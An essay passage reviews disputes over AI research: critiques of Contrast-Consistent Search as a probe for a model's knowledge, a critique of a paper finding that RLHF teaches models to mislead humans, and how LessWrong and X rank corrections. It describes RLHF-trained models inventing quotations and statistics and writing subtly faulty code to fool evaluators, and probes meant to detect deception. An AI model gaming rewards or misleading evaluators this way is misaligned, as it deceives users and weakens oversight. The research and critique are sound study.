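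Burns (2022) set out his larger hopes in a companion post on the Alignment Forum. People can't check the answers of a model that knows far more than they do. A method that needs no human answers avoids this problem, so its success on ordinary questions may be evidence that it will work on superhuman ones. Burns expected a future model to have only a few "truth-like" features, such as what it believes and what a human would say. One to three further yes/no facts might then be enough to identify the model's own beliefs.

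He was more careful in this post than in the paper, writing that the results didn't show that current models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that CCS could separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say. Many readers were less cautious. About a year later, a reviewer on LessWrong recalled that OpenAI's alignment team had been very excited, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, had called the work "Very Dignified Work!"

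### Roger's experiments

Roger (2023) found the research direction promising but thought people were too excited about it. For his post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, he modified the original code and ran it on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained on correct answers was at least 90 per cent accurate. Burns and Ye answered many of his questions beforehand.

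One of his results supported the paper. A single CCS probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as a separate probe for each, so CCS was not just finding a different pattern in each dataset.

His other results were less favourable. Probes with random, untrained settings reached about 75 per cent accuracy on some easy datasets. This is partly because a probe's output can be read two ways and the more accurate reading is scored, so a probe that is right 25 per cent of the time counts as right 75 per cent of the time. Roger concluded that researchers should compare CCS with random probes, not with a coin flip.

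Roger then trained 20 probes in sequence, each using a direction in the activations at right angles to all the earlier ones. Their accuracy hardly declined. On UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92 per cent and the second 91. He inferred that there were many truth-like features, and that it would take at least 20 yes/no facts to find the right one, far more than Burns had hoped.

Roger also calculated the loss on questions held out from training. A probe that always outputs 0.4 has a loss of (0.4 − 0.6)² + 0.4² = 0.2, and trained probes sometimes had a higher loss. They often assigned probabilities near 1 to both "Yes" and "No", or near 0 to both. The results in the paper's opening figure looked better because they came from training data, though they were not labeled as such.

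On GPT-J, the accuracy of CCS fell sharply when Roger added a phrase such as "That's right!" to the end of the text, but a probe trained on correct answers was unaffected. Reading the activations eight layers earlier made CCS more robust.

### What the original authors conceded

One of the paper's authors replied point by point under Roger's post and agreed with most of it, including the need for random probes as a baseline. The author accepted that nobody knew whether CCS had found a model's "beliefs", and doubted that current models had any in a deep sense.

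The author also admitted that the team had forgotten to label the figure. They had already corrected the version for ICLR, the conference that published the paper, presumably because Roger had asked about the figure before posting. The arXiv caption now specifies the "train split" too, with no explanation of the change. The "Hot Mess" team's conference abstract, by contrast, still had the disputed wording two months after the criticism.

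The author disputed two of Roger's interpretations. First, CCS beat random probes by a large margin, because going from 75 to 95 per cent accuracy removes four fifths of the errors. Second, 20 probes at right angles to each other might all sort the questions into the same two groups, which would make them equivalent for the method's purposes.

A commenter gave a mathematical example that supports the second objection. Suppose a model stores the same number, with a little noise, in 20 places. Twenty probes that each read a different place would be at right angles to one another and nearly perfect, yet there would be only one feature. Subtracting the average of the 20 numbers from each of them would remove almost everything the probes could use. Roger had similarly found that removing one well-chosen direction reduced the accuracy of CCS to about chance. His experiment therefore shows that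 CCS doesn't find a unique direction, but not that the model has 20 different truth features.

### Emmons on the source of the accuracy

Burns and colleagues had also tried standard statistical methods on their contrast pairs, the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question. Emmons pointed out in his post, without needing a new experiment, that CCS improved little on these methods. One of them, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction in which the differences between the paired activations vary most. Another, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), as used here, looks for a direction that separates these differences into two clusters.

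| Method | Trained on correct answers? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | No | 67.2% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | No | 69.2% |
| LDA on contrast pairs | No | 69.8% |
| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| Ordinary probe (ceiling) | Yes | 83.7% |

PCA and LDA reached 97 and 98 per cent of CCS's accuracy. Emmons concluded that most of that accuracy came from the contrast pairs and that the new loss added little.

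He also explained why the methods might behave alike, using a calculation that he credited to Nora Belrose. Let a and b be the scores that a direction gives to the two halves of a pair, each averaging zero over all questions. PCA looks for the direction with the largest average of

(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab.

The squares are large when the scores are far from zero, which is a form of confidence. The last term adds to the total when a and b have opposite signs, which is a form of consistency. So although PCA was not designed to find truth, on contrast pairs it rewards roughly the same things as the CCS loss.

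Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, later tested the two parts of the loss separately. On statements about which country a city is in, full CCS scored 99 per cent, the confidence term alone 98 and the consistency term alone 70. On film reviews the figures were 87, 81 and 60. The idea that a statement and its negation should have opposite truth values motivated the method but contributed little as a training objective. Schouten and Bloem also found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary most, whatever those directions represent.

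### A proof in two lines

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), mostly at Google DeepMind, made a more basic objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Burns and colleagues had argued that few features of a model besides truth would be consistent in the required way. Farquhar's team proved that any yes/no feature of the questions, however irrelevant, can satisfy the loss.

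Let h be such a feature, equal to 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. It could record whether the question contains the letter z. Set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then:

Consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

Confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

The loss is 0, the lowest possible value, and the probe's answer to every question is h. A probe that tracks the truth can't have a lower loss, so the loss alone cannot identify knowledge.

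Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the proof shows only that such probes exist, not that the simple probes used in CCS can express them or that training will find them. CCS might still find truth in practice if truth is the easiest feature to find, a possibility that had to be tested.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The main experiments used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and prompts about whether film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. PCA and another standard method then sorted the reviews by the added word, and their accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes also separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly.

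This is surprising because both halves of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them the same probability and have a high loss. The probe has to combine the added word with the answer, giving a high probability to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed". When readers asked about this on the Alignment Forum, one of the researchers explained that the model seems to represent the combination in a separate direction, which the subtraction in step 3 doesn't remove.

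Real datasets are unlikely to contain such an obvious distraction, so the researchers tried a character's opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everybody copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned version of another model, T5, her opinion had to appear several times before the effect was clear.

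In a subtler test, Alice sorted short texts by topic but always gave a wrong answer when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while PCA mostly gave the right one. The probes differed only in their random starting points. Farquhar and colleagues reported all of them, but Burns and colleagues had trained ten and kept the one with the lowest loss, so the original procedure wouldn't necessarily fail half the time.

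The researchers also tried three reasonable wordings of the same task on questions that exploit common misconceptions. Telling the model to interpret each question literally improved accuracy. A method that detects what a model knows shouldn't depend on such an instruction, and someone who doesn't know the answers can't tell which wording is best.

Together, the experiments show that CCS can follow whatever feature is most prominent. It did well with the ordinary film-review prompts, so the abstract's statement that existing methods "do not discover knowledge" is too strong if it means that they always fail. The experiments also don't prove that CCS found Alice's beliefs. In a footnote, the researchers concede that the probe may simply have checked whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer.

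### What the preprint took from the posts

Farquhar and colleagues cite Huben, Roger and Emmons, and thank Burns and Roger for discussions and comments on drafts. They use Roger's random probes as a baseline. Roger had also noted in a footnote that the loss favours low probabilities, since the best constant answer is 0.4 rather than 0.5. The DeepMind team cites that footnote and corrects the bias. Their experiments also confirmed Emmons's point, finding that CCS and PCA usually gave similar answers.

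The preprint added the proof and the controlled experiments. Roger had shown that accurate probes were not unique, and Emmons had shown that the loss added little accuracy, but neither had made CCS learn something plainly unrelated to truth. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann had come closest. In a July 2023 preprint, later published in *Philosophical Studies*, they argued that consistency can't guarantee truth and reported probes that had learned something else.

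Farquhar and colleagues left out some of the forum discussion. They cite Roger's 20 probes as showing that there is more than one "knowledge-like classifier", without mentioning the objection that the probes might all give the same answers. They also write that PCA "ignores" the consistency structure "entirely", although Emmons had shown that PCA on contrast pairs rewards consistency. They suggest that if two methods with such different motivations behave alike, future methods probably will too, but Emmons's result weakens this argument because it shows that the two methods are not so different.

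The preprint presents Burns's side mainly as a possible reply that a model has only a few truth-like features and researchers could check them all. The DeepMind team disagrees because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many people and groups. They offer no experiment on this point. They tried to make CCS reveal the beliefs of people with different politics, but the results were too messy to use.

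In the nine months between Roger's post and the preprint, people kept starting projects on CCS. A LessWrong member who recommended the DeepMind team's summary that December knew of dozens of people who had wanted to work in this direction in the previous year or two. Roger had already warned in his post that CCS might not find beliefs, but he also called the research promising and gave advice on getting cleaner results. The DeepMind team estimated a less than 5 per cent chance that CCS would be directly useful for alignment.

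### How later papers describe CCS

Researchers working on similar methods have accepted the criticism. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a peer-reviewed conference paper, builds on Farquhar's finding with a method intended to remove distracting features before training the probe. Schouten and Bloem present CCS as a way to find any yes/no feature, and see the fact that it isn't specific to truth as a possible advantage. On a set of everyday cause-and-effect questions, they found that the most consistent direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, even though nobody had planted that distraction.

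Other papers use CCS as a baseline. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), CCS scored 63 per cent on a test of common misconceptions, against 90.9 per cent for the newer method. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that CCS probes often did worse than chance on ordinary factual questions after a long conversation, even though the researchers had kept only probes that scored at least 90 per cent without the conversation.

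The original claim also still appears in newer papers. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) describes CCS as extracting "latent factual beliefs". In August 2026, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cited Burns and colleagues as evidence that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. That passage does not mention the later objections.

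Researchers now mostly cite the preprint instead of the posts. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) does cite Emmons's post. Schouten and Bloem cite Farquhar's team for the corrected loss and list no forum posts, so their readers won't learn that Roger had spotted the bias.

Roger is a co-author of the most thorough recent test, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). The team added a character's agreement to one of two solutions to a maths problem, much as Farquhar's team had done with Alice, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. They cite Farquhar's team for the finding that CCS can learn the wrong feature, and Mallen and colleagues for the random-probe baseline, which Roger had recommended in 2023. Their references include a LessWrong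 post, so they did not exclude forum posts in general.

Canavan and colleagues also tested what happens when most of the training examples have the same correct answer, as would be the case in a search for rare malicious code. They write that they know of no earlier work on this problem for methods without labelled answers. But an Alignment Forum post from August 2023, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, had already demonstrated the problem for CCS. Farquhar's preprint doesn't cite that post either.

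## A paper on models misleading humans and the check of its code

The slowest of the six refutations took more than fourteen months to appear. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reported that a widely used training method had made language models better at persuading people that wrong answers were right. The preprint came out on 19 September 2024, and ICLR accepted the paper for its 2025 meeting. On 1 December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll posted *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* on LessWrong, arguing that faults in the training code probably explained much of the effect.

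The critics originally wanted to build on the paper by repeating its experiments with feedback from AI instead of people. Their work began during Fluri's 2024 internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. They had no rival method to promote, although one of them had written about a related danger in models trained on feedback from their users. The critique does not apply to that earlier work.

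### How the experiment measured misleading

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers or choose the better of two, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements. The developers then have the language model answer many questions and adjust it, often with an algorithm called PPO, so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. If the reward model gives high scores to answers that merely look right, the language model may learn to produce such answers.

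Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained in this way would also fool people. They called this effect "U-Sophistry", with the U for "unintended", to distinguish their work from earlier studies in which researchers had made a model misleading on purpose.

The study used two tasks. In the reading task, based on the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators, who included teachers, writers and editors, could consult the text and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the programming task, based on the APPS dataset, the model wrote a program to solve a given problem. Ten evaluators with Python experience had about ten minutes to read each program and run it on their own inputs.

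The researchers tried two reward models on the reading task, so there were three training settings. This table shows the share of wrong outputs that the evaluators accepted as right.

| Setting | Source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | Reward model trained on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general | Reward model trained on chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
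| Programming | The two easiest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The models did not get better at the tasks. Depending on the setting, between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators made more mistakes after the training, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the rises. The evaluators weren't being lazy either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540).

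The trained models had learned to invent statistics, quote selectively and argue consistently for a single answer. One faulty program passed all four tests that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the tests in the dataset. The critics disputed what had caused these results but not the measurements themselves.

### What each reward could detect

In the task-specific reading setting, Wen's team trained the reward model on 8,525 examples. Chandna and colleagues found that the code gave the reward model the question, the two possible answers and the language model's argument, but not the text the question was about. The reward model therefore couldn't check whether an answer was right, and could at best learn what arguments for right answers tend to sound like.

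The language model also lacked information. The code cut each text off after about 482 tokens, roughly a page, although the model used, Llama 2, could take in 4,096. The critics showed GPT-4o the full and shortened texts and asked whether the shortened one was enough to settle the question unambiguously. GPT-4o judged that it wasn't for 88.6 per cent of the training questions. It answered 95 per cent of those questions correctly from the full text, so its judgement deserves some trust. But a text that fails this strict test may still contain clues that help a model guess better than chance.

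Suppose the question is why a character leaves her island, and the story gives the reason on its ninth page. The language model is given only the first page, so it picks an answer and makes up a quotation to support it. The reward model is given none of the story and can't tell an invented quotation from a real one, so it gives the more convincing argument a higher score. After thousands of rounds of training, the language model's arguments are more convincing, but its answers are correct no more often. An evaluator with three minutes will then accept more of its wrong answers. This would produce the reported effect even if RLHF has no general tendency to make models misleading.

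In the general reading setting, the reward model had learned from 38,716 human choices between pairs of chatbot answers. The critics did not object to that data, but they said the code again left out the text when the reward model scored answers in the reading task. Without the text, even an excellent judge of arguments would have had to guess which answers were correct. The language model also received the same shortened texts as in the task-specific setting.

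In the programming setting, a program earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for the problem, with no learned reward model. The critics object that the paper's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions (35 per cent according to their summary, 30 according to their detailed account) and limited every program to 384 tokens. They don't call the reward itself a bug. A model that risks running out of space may write denser code, which is harder for people to check. Wen's team did find that faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic after training. But the critics don't report measuring whether programs got shorter, and they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if the length limits explained most of the effect.

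The two easy tests are a more likely cause. For example, a program meant to find the largest number in a list might start from 0 and replace that value whenever it finds a bigger one. It works on 3, 1, 2 but returns 0 for −3, −1, −2. If both easy tests contain positive numbers, this program earns the same reward as a correct one. An evaluator in a hurry will probably try positive numbers too, so training on such a reward favours programs that pass the checks people think of first. This is close to what the paper set out to study, so the critique is much weaker for programming than for reading.

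An experiment in the paper's appendix, which the critics don't discuss, helps to separate these causes. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward given only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. Correctness improved, and the models misled evaluators far less often. If these runs had the same length limits, as seems likely, then cutting the text short can't have produced the effect by itself, and the flawed reward must have mattered more. On the reading task, the most likely cause would then be the text missing from the reward model's input.

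### Repeating the reading experiment

Chandna and colleagues first reran the general reading setting almost unchanged and, as in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. They then tested the starting model that Wen's team had published, and it answered B in 88.5 per cent of cases. Wen's team had not known about this. This odd behaviour led the critics to read the code closely.

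For the corrected version they made three changes:

1. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model of similar size that can take in about 128,000 tokens.
2. They gave the full text to both the language model and the reward model.
3. They told the language model to reason before answering, and rewrote the prompts to resemble those of an earlier study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The new prompts describe a checker that marks each quotation as verified or unverified.

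They also ran an ablation, a test that removes one component to see what it contributes. They kept the new model and prompts but again shortened the text given to the language model and withheld the text from the reward model.

| Run | Full text? | Accuracy before and after training | Did accuracy fall as the reward rose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | No | About 52% to about 50% | Yes |
| Critics' rerun of the original | No | Slight fall | Yes |
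| All three changes | Yes | 49% to 72% | No |
| New model and prompts only | No | Stayed close to chance | No |

Guessing between two possible answers scores 50 per cent. The corrected run finished far above that, so models trained with the full text learned something about the task. The critics' appendix gives a different starting point for this run, 36 per cent, and an endpoint of 70 per cent. The starting score is probably so far below chance because some answers were unfinished, which the critics say was a problem early in training. If so, part of the apparent gain from 36 per cent came from learning to finish an answer in the right format.

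The ablation contradicts one of the critics' conclusions. They write in their summary that the reward hacking was "entirely due to" the reward model's missing text and the language model's shortened text. But the run with the new model and prompts still had both faults, and its accuracy did not fall. So switching the model and prompts was enough to remove the reward hacking as the critics define it. The full text accounts for the large gain in accuracy.

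Chandna and colleagues did not test the new model and the new prompts separately. The quotation checker is an obvious possible cause of the change, because inventing quotations no longer earns a higher reward if they are marked as unverified in the reward model's input. They reasonably argue that the original result would look fragile whichever change removed the hacking. If it was the new model, the effect may not carry over to other models, and if it was the prompts, the effect may not survive small improvements in the training setup.

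Their definition of reward hacking is also crude. It requires the reward to rise while accuracy falls, and in the original experiment accuracy fell by only about two points. A model whose accuracy stays at chance while its reward rises doesn't meet the definition, but it may still have become more persuasive.

The critics did not repeat the human study, which the paper is known for. They adopt the paper's reasoning that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can learn to exploit people. But a model can become more accurate and more persuasive at the same time. Suppose that 50 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, and people accept 20 of the wrong ones, or 40 per cent. After further training, only 28 of 100 are wrong, but people accept 17 of those, or 61 per cent. People now accept fewer wrong answers in total, but they are more likely to accept any given wrong answer. The corrected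 run can't rule this out, because it measured only reward and accuracy.

There is therefore good evidence that the setup caused the failure to improve at reading. It is much less clear how a better setup would affect the human evaluators' error rate.

The critics also agree that optimising for human approval clearly gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the paper shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary RLHF, where hired annotators provide the ratings.

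### Wen's reply

The forum post includes an unsigned reply from the paper's side. A commenter attributed it to Jiaxin Wen, the first author, who had been in contact with the critics.

Wen's main defence was that the team had deliberately designed imperfect rewards. In the reply, Wen called the work a "model organism", meaning a model in which researchers create a problem on purpose to study it. But the team had not prompted the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded it for deceiving them, so in Wen's view the misleading of human evaluators was still unintended.

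This is partly right. The training didn't guarantee that arguments which fooled a reward model would also fool people who had the text, so the result with evaluators was a real finding. The critics' suggestion that the paper belongs among studies of intended deception is also a little odd, because if the missing text was a bug, the deception was even less intended than Wen claims.

The critics' objection to the word "standard" is stronger. The abstract describes "a standard RLHF pipeline", and elsewhere the paper contrasts its "standard, innocuous practices" with an earlier study that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked". It also warns that developers might overlook the problem in their own models. Few readers would gather from this that the researchers had built in the flaws deliberately.

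The word also affects how to interpret the paper's last experiment. Other researchers had found that a probe reading the activations could almost perfectly detect faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it. On the RLHF-trained model, a similar probe did little better than chance. Wen and colleagues concluded that naturally occurring deception may differ from the artificial kind. But perhaps the RLHF-trained model simply didn't know that its programs were wrong, in which case there was no concealment for a probe to detect.

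Wen also defended leaving the text out of the reward model's input as realistic, because people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer they rate. But the paper's own evaluators, who had only three minutes, were given the text and could at least look for a quotation. The reward model couldn't, so it was a weaker judge than the hurried people it was supposed to imitate.

The reply cites two studies as precedents, including the debate study whose prompts the critics borrowed. Judges in the debate study couldn't read the whole text either, but they had a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine, and in some versions an opposing debater argued for the other answer. Three of the paper's authors had co-written that study, so they knew how it worked. Judges' limited time is also no reason to withhold most of the text from the model that has to answer the question.

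Wen separately defended the shortened texts, saying that popular training software often cuts off long inputs and that smaller companies may not have the computing power to avoid it. That may be true, but Llama 2 could have read more than eight times as much as the code allowed. It would make more sense for a company with a tight budget to choose shorter texts than to train its model on questions it usually can't answer. Wen added that the effect of such details on deception is worth studying. That would require comparing runs with and without shortened text. The critics made this comparison for accuracy, but the paper did not include it at all.

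The critics complain that the paper never mentions these choices. This is slightly too strong, because a table in the appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the text isn't among them. But the table also omits the text from the language model's inputs, even though that model received part of it, so a careful reader could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand.

### An AI model's search for more bugs

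The commenter who attributed the reply to Wen sided with the critics. The commenter had assumed the paper's setup was natural and listed later papers whose authors had evidently done the same. The commenter thought Wen was unwilling to admit a flaw, and planned to be more cautious with Wen's other papers.

The same person had asked Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, to look for bugs in the original code. It found the shortened inputs and reported a few possible bugs in the PPO implementation, which the commenter had not checked.

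They are leads that somebody should follow up, because a fault in PPO might affect all three settings, including programming, where the critique is weakest. Two results suggest that any such fault did not stop the models from learning. Correctness improved when Wen's team rewarded it directly, and the critics reached 72 per cent accuracy with a modified copy of the same code, though they may have changed the relevant parts. A bug could still have distorted the results. Finding the shortened inputs is weak evidence of the AI model's skill, since the post had already described them and the commenter may have told the model what to look for.

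Such a search takes little effort and might have exposed the missing text soon after the code's release. But testing how a fault affects the results still takes a lot of computing. Each of the critics' runs with full texts needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, and they sometimes waited days for access. They write that their tight computing budget contributed to the long delay. The tight budget and a lack of time also partly explain why they did not test the new model and the new prompts separately.

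According to the forum post, the critics had privately sent the paper's author initial results in late 2024 and more in June 2025. The author therefore knew of at least some of their concerns before ICLR met in April 2025, while readers of the paper didn't learn of them until December.

### From LessWrong to ICLR

ICLR then accepted the critique for its 2026 blogposts track, which publishes reviewed posts about existing research. The conference had accepted the refuted paper a year earlier. The blogpost's title, abstract and most of its text are the same as on LessWrong, but several of the differences favour the critics.

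The conference version no longer includes the reply section. Two sentences in the body still report that the authors considered the flaws part of a realistic design, and that Wen had pointed to judges in earlier work who couldn't see the whole text. But the paper leaves out that Wen denied rewarding deception and that the authors defended the shortened texts as common practice, so readers need the forum post to judge the dispute fairly.

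The critics also made a stronger claim in the conference version than on LessWrong, without new experiments to support it. On LessWrong they wrote that their evidence "is not comprehensive". In the conference version they call it "only partial" but add that the bugs are "themselves sufficient to threaten the validity of the conclusions". The stronger claim is reasonable for the reading task, because a reward model can't judge correctness without the text, but not for programming, where the critics doubted that the length limits explained most of the effect.

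The critics also shortened the account of their contact with the authors in the conference version. They mention only June, so readers will probably assume that nobody had raised the problem with the authors before the paper's presentation at ICLR. The critics left out the remark that one of them had published on a related danger, too.

The errors in the critique remained after review. The conference version still attributes the reward hacking "entirely" to the two faults, although the ablation a few paragraphs later contradicts this. It also gives two different figures for the share of shortened programming problems.

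The original paper's ICLR proceedings page and 2025 conference page both show the abstract with the phrase about a standard pipeline, and neither mentions the dispute or links to the critique. Researchers continue to cite the paper, including in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (April 2026) and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026).

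## How karma and virality reward criticism

LessWrong and X both rank posts without checking whether a critic is right. The critics of the RLHF paper spent more than a year on their work and then published on LessWrong, where readers' votes largely decide how long a post stays in view, and established users' votes count for more. Halawi, who attacked the forecasting bot within a day or two, depended on X's ranking software, which predicts how each user will react to a post.

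### How LessWrong counts votes

LessWrong's users can vote a post or comment up or down, with either an ordinary vote or a strong one. The moderators encourage people to upvote what they want to see more of, which isn't quite the same as what they think is correct. The value of a vote depends on the voter's karma, the sum of the scores on everything that person has written there. This table shows some of the values as of April 2024, taken from the site's wiki (jimrandomh, in *Vote Strength*).

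| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Suppose thirty people join LessWrong to support a critique, and each upvotes it. Four established users with 25,000 karma each consider it unfair and strongly downvote it. The newcomers add 30 points and the four subtract 40, so the critique ends up at −10 even though most voters supported it. Strong votes wouldn't help the newcomers, because a strong vote from an account without karma is also worth only one point.

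If the four had used ordinary votes, the score would have been +22. A post's score therefore depends heavily on whether established users choose to vote strongly, and their habits differ. One wrote that they had cast fewer strong votes as their voting power grew, and another thought it unethical to exaggerate their own voice.

Weighting votes by karma is meant to give more influence to people who have earned the community's trust, but people can earn karma with posts on almost any subject. Someone with 25,000 karma from essays on history has a strong vote worth ten times that of a newly registered statistician, even when both are judging a machine-learning experiment. The Alignment Forum keeps a separate score that counts only votes from people entitled to vote there, which is the closest either site comes to a vote among specialists.

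A popular critique also increases its author's influence. If a newcomer's first post earned 182 karma, their strong vote would rise from one point to three. But the software limits how often heavily downvoted users can post, so an unpopular critic may be unable to answer objections quickly.

Since 2022, comments have had agreement votes as well as karma, so readers can show that they value an objection even though they think it is wrong. Posts have only karma, so when a refutation is a post, readers can vote on whether they agree with the replies but not with the refutation itself.

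### How a post sinks

LessWrong's developers took the formula for ordering recent posts from Hacker News. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gives it as follows, leaving aside penalties for certain stories:

Rank = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8

LessWrong's ranking formula uses karma in place of votes, though the developers may have changed its numbers since. Age has a larger exponent than karma, so every post eventually sinks. A critique with 100 karma after 24 hours has a score of about 0.11, and a two-hour-old post needs only 3 karma to appear above it. To keep the same score, the critique would need about 1,040 karma after three days and about 9,100 after eight.

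The formula uses the age of the critique, not the paper's. A refutation posted fourteen months after a paper therefore enters the list on the same terms as one posted in the first week, although fewer readers may still care. A late comment is at a disadvantage because it appears under a post that has already dropped down the list. One user complained that early comments collect votes while people are still reading, stay at the top and then collect more, so good late comments go unnoticed. The user suggested sorting comments by votes per view.

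Authors who take time to answer a critique may reply after it has left the front page. Sohl-Dickstein replied in the comments on RobertM's critique of "Hot Mess" more than a week after it was posted, when it had probably already dropped off. A separate feed of recent comments gives late replies some visibility, but only until newer comments push them down.

Moderators can extend a post's life by "curating" it, which they do for about three posts a week. They email these posts to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and typically over half opened each email. Moderators choose from posts they consider to be of lasting interest and written to explain rather than persuade. A rebuttal of a recent paper doesn't obviously fit that description, so curation may favour critics who draw a general lesson.

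### What is known about ranking on X

X first published parts of its ranking code in 2023. It released a new version in January 2026, but Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that the weights for different reactions were apparently missing. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported similar doubts. X added the working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), an article on a Russian security site. Slashdot reported that X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said outsiders could run some parts of the system themselves.

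For each user, the software gathers candidate posts, about 1,700 of them in the 2025 version. It estimates the probability p of each possible reaction to a post, multiplies it by a weight w and adds up the results:

Score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

In 2023, Twitter's open-source algorithm gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. The August 2026 weights were 5 for a reply and 5 for a quote, in which a user reposts something with a comment (Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*). CSMaP's *what can we learn from twitters open source algorithm*, an early analysis from a New York University research centre, mistakenly valued a reply at 27 reposts, when it was worth 27 likes, or 13.5 reposts.

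The weights X gives to different user actions keep changing. According to Antipov's August headline, copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like. In December the commentator Peter Mick, who reads each release with Claude's help, put the copied link at 20 points and the like at 0.708, a ratio of about 28 (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). Marking a post as "not interested" subtracted 55.72 points, up from 43.2 in August.

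With these December weights, the same technical correction can do well with one audience and badly with another. This example uses invented probabilities and leaves out all other reactions.

| Predicted reaction | Weight | Alignment researcher | General reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the post | 0.708 | 10% | 2% |
| Copies the link | 20 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Marks "not interested" | −55.72 | 0.2% | 1% |
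| Total score | | 0.16 | −0.52 |

Researchers may well see the correction, but general readers probably won't. If the announcement was written in plain language and reached both groups, many people will see the claim without learning what was wrong with it.

### What this means for corrections

A critic on X can reply under the announcement, quote it or write a separate post. None of X's published ranking weights measures whether a post is true, and they appear to treat hostile and admiring replies alike. Many critical replies may therefore lead the software to show the announcement to more people, and quoting it may have the same effect. In the 2023 weights, a reply that the post's author engaged with counted 150 times as much as a like, so authors could have gained reach by arguing with critics under their own threads.

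Replies also depend on the announcement staying in circulation. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the 2025 code removed posts older than 48 hours from the main feed. If the current system does the same, a reply posted on the third day will mostly reach people who go looking for the announcement. Halawi's thread came early enough to reach some of the original audience, but FutureSearch's critique appeared on 12 September, more than 48 hours after the announcement.

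A separate post gets its own 48 hours, but the score does not direct it to people who saw the original claim. Mick reports that X tests new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers by showing them to some strangers, at around the sixteenth place in their feeds. This applies to original posts, so an unknown critic may do better to write one than to reply. Replies from unknown critics have probably become less visible since July 2026, when X began to favour replies from people users already follow (Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*).

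Two possible changes at X could affect refutations in opposite directions. X is developing models that predict how long people will read, which might help detailed arguments, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) called the effect uncertain. The code also contains a "negativity" penalty, which was switched off when Mick described it in December. If switched on, it would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70 per cent if the post got more than 7 reposts per 100 likes or far more link clicks than usual. A thread that links to a full critique could easily meet either condition without being negative in tone.

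All this is inferred from code, and nobody outside X can fully check it. Bekavac and Mayer identified 13 places where the 2025 version relies on models, lists or settings that X had not released. They also note that outsiders can't confirm that X runs the code it published. The August 2026 release filled some of the gaps, but Mick still found a switch missing in December.

### Comparing karma with views

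Four counts from the disputes give an idea of scale.

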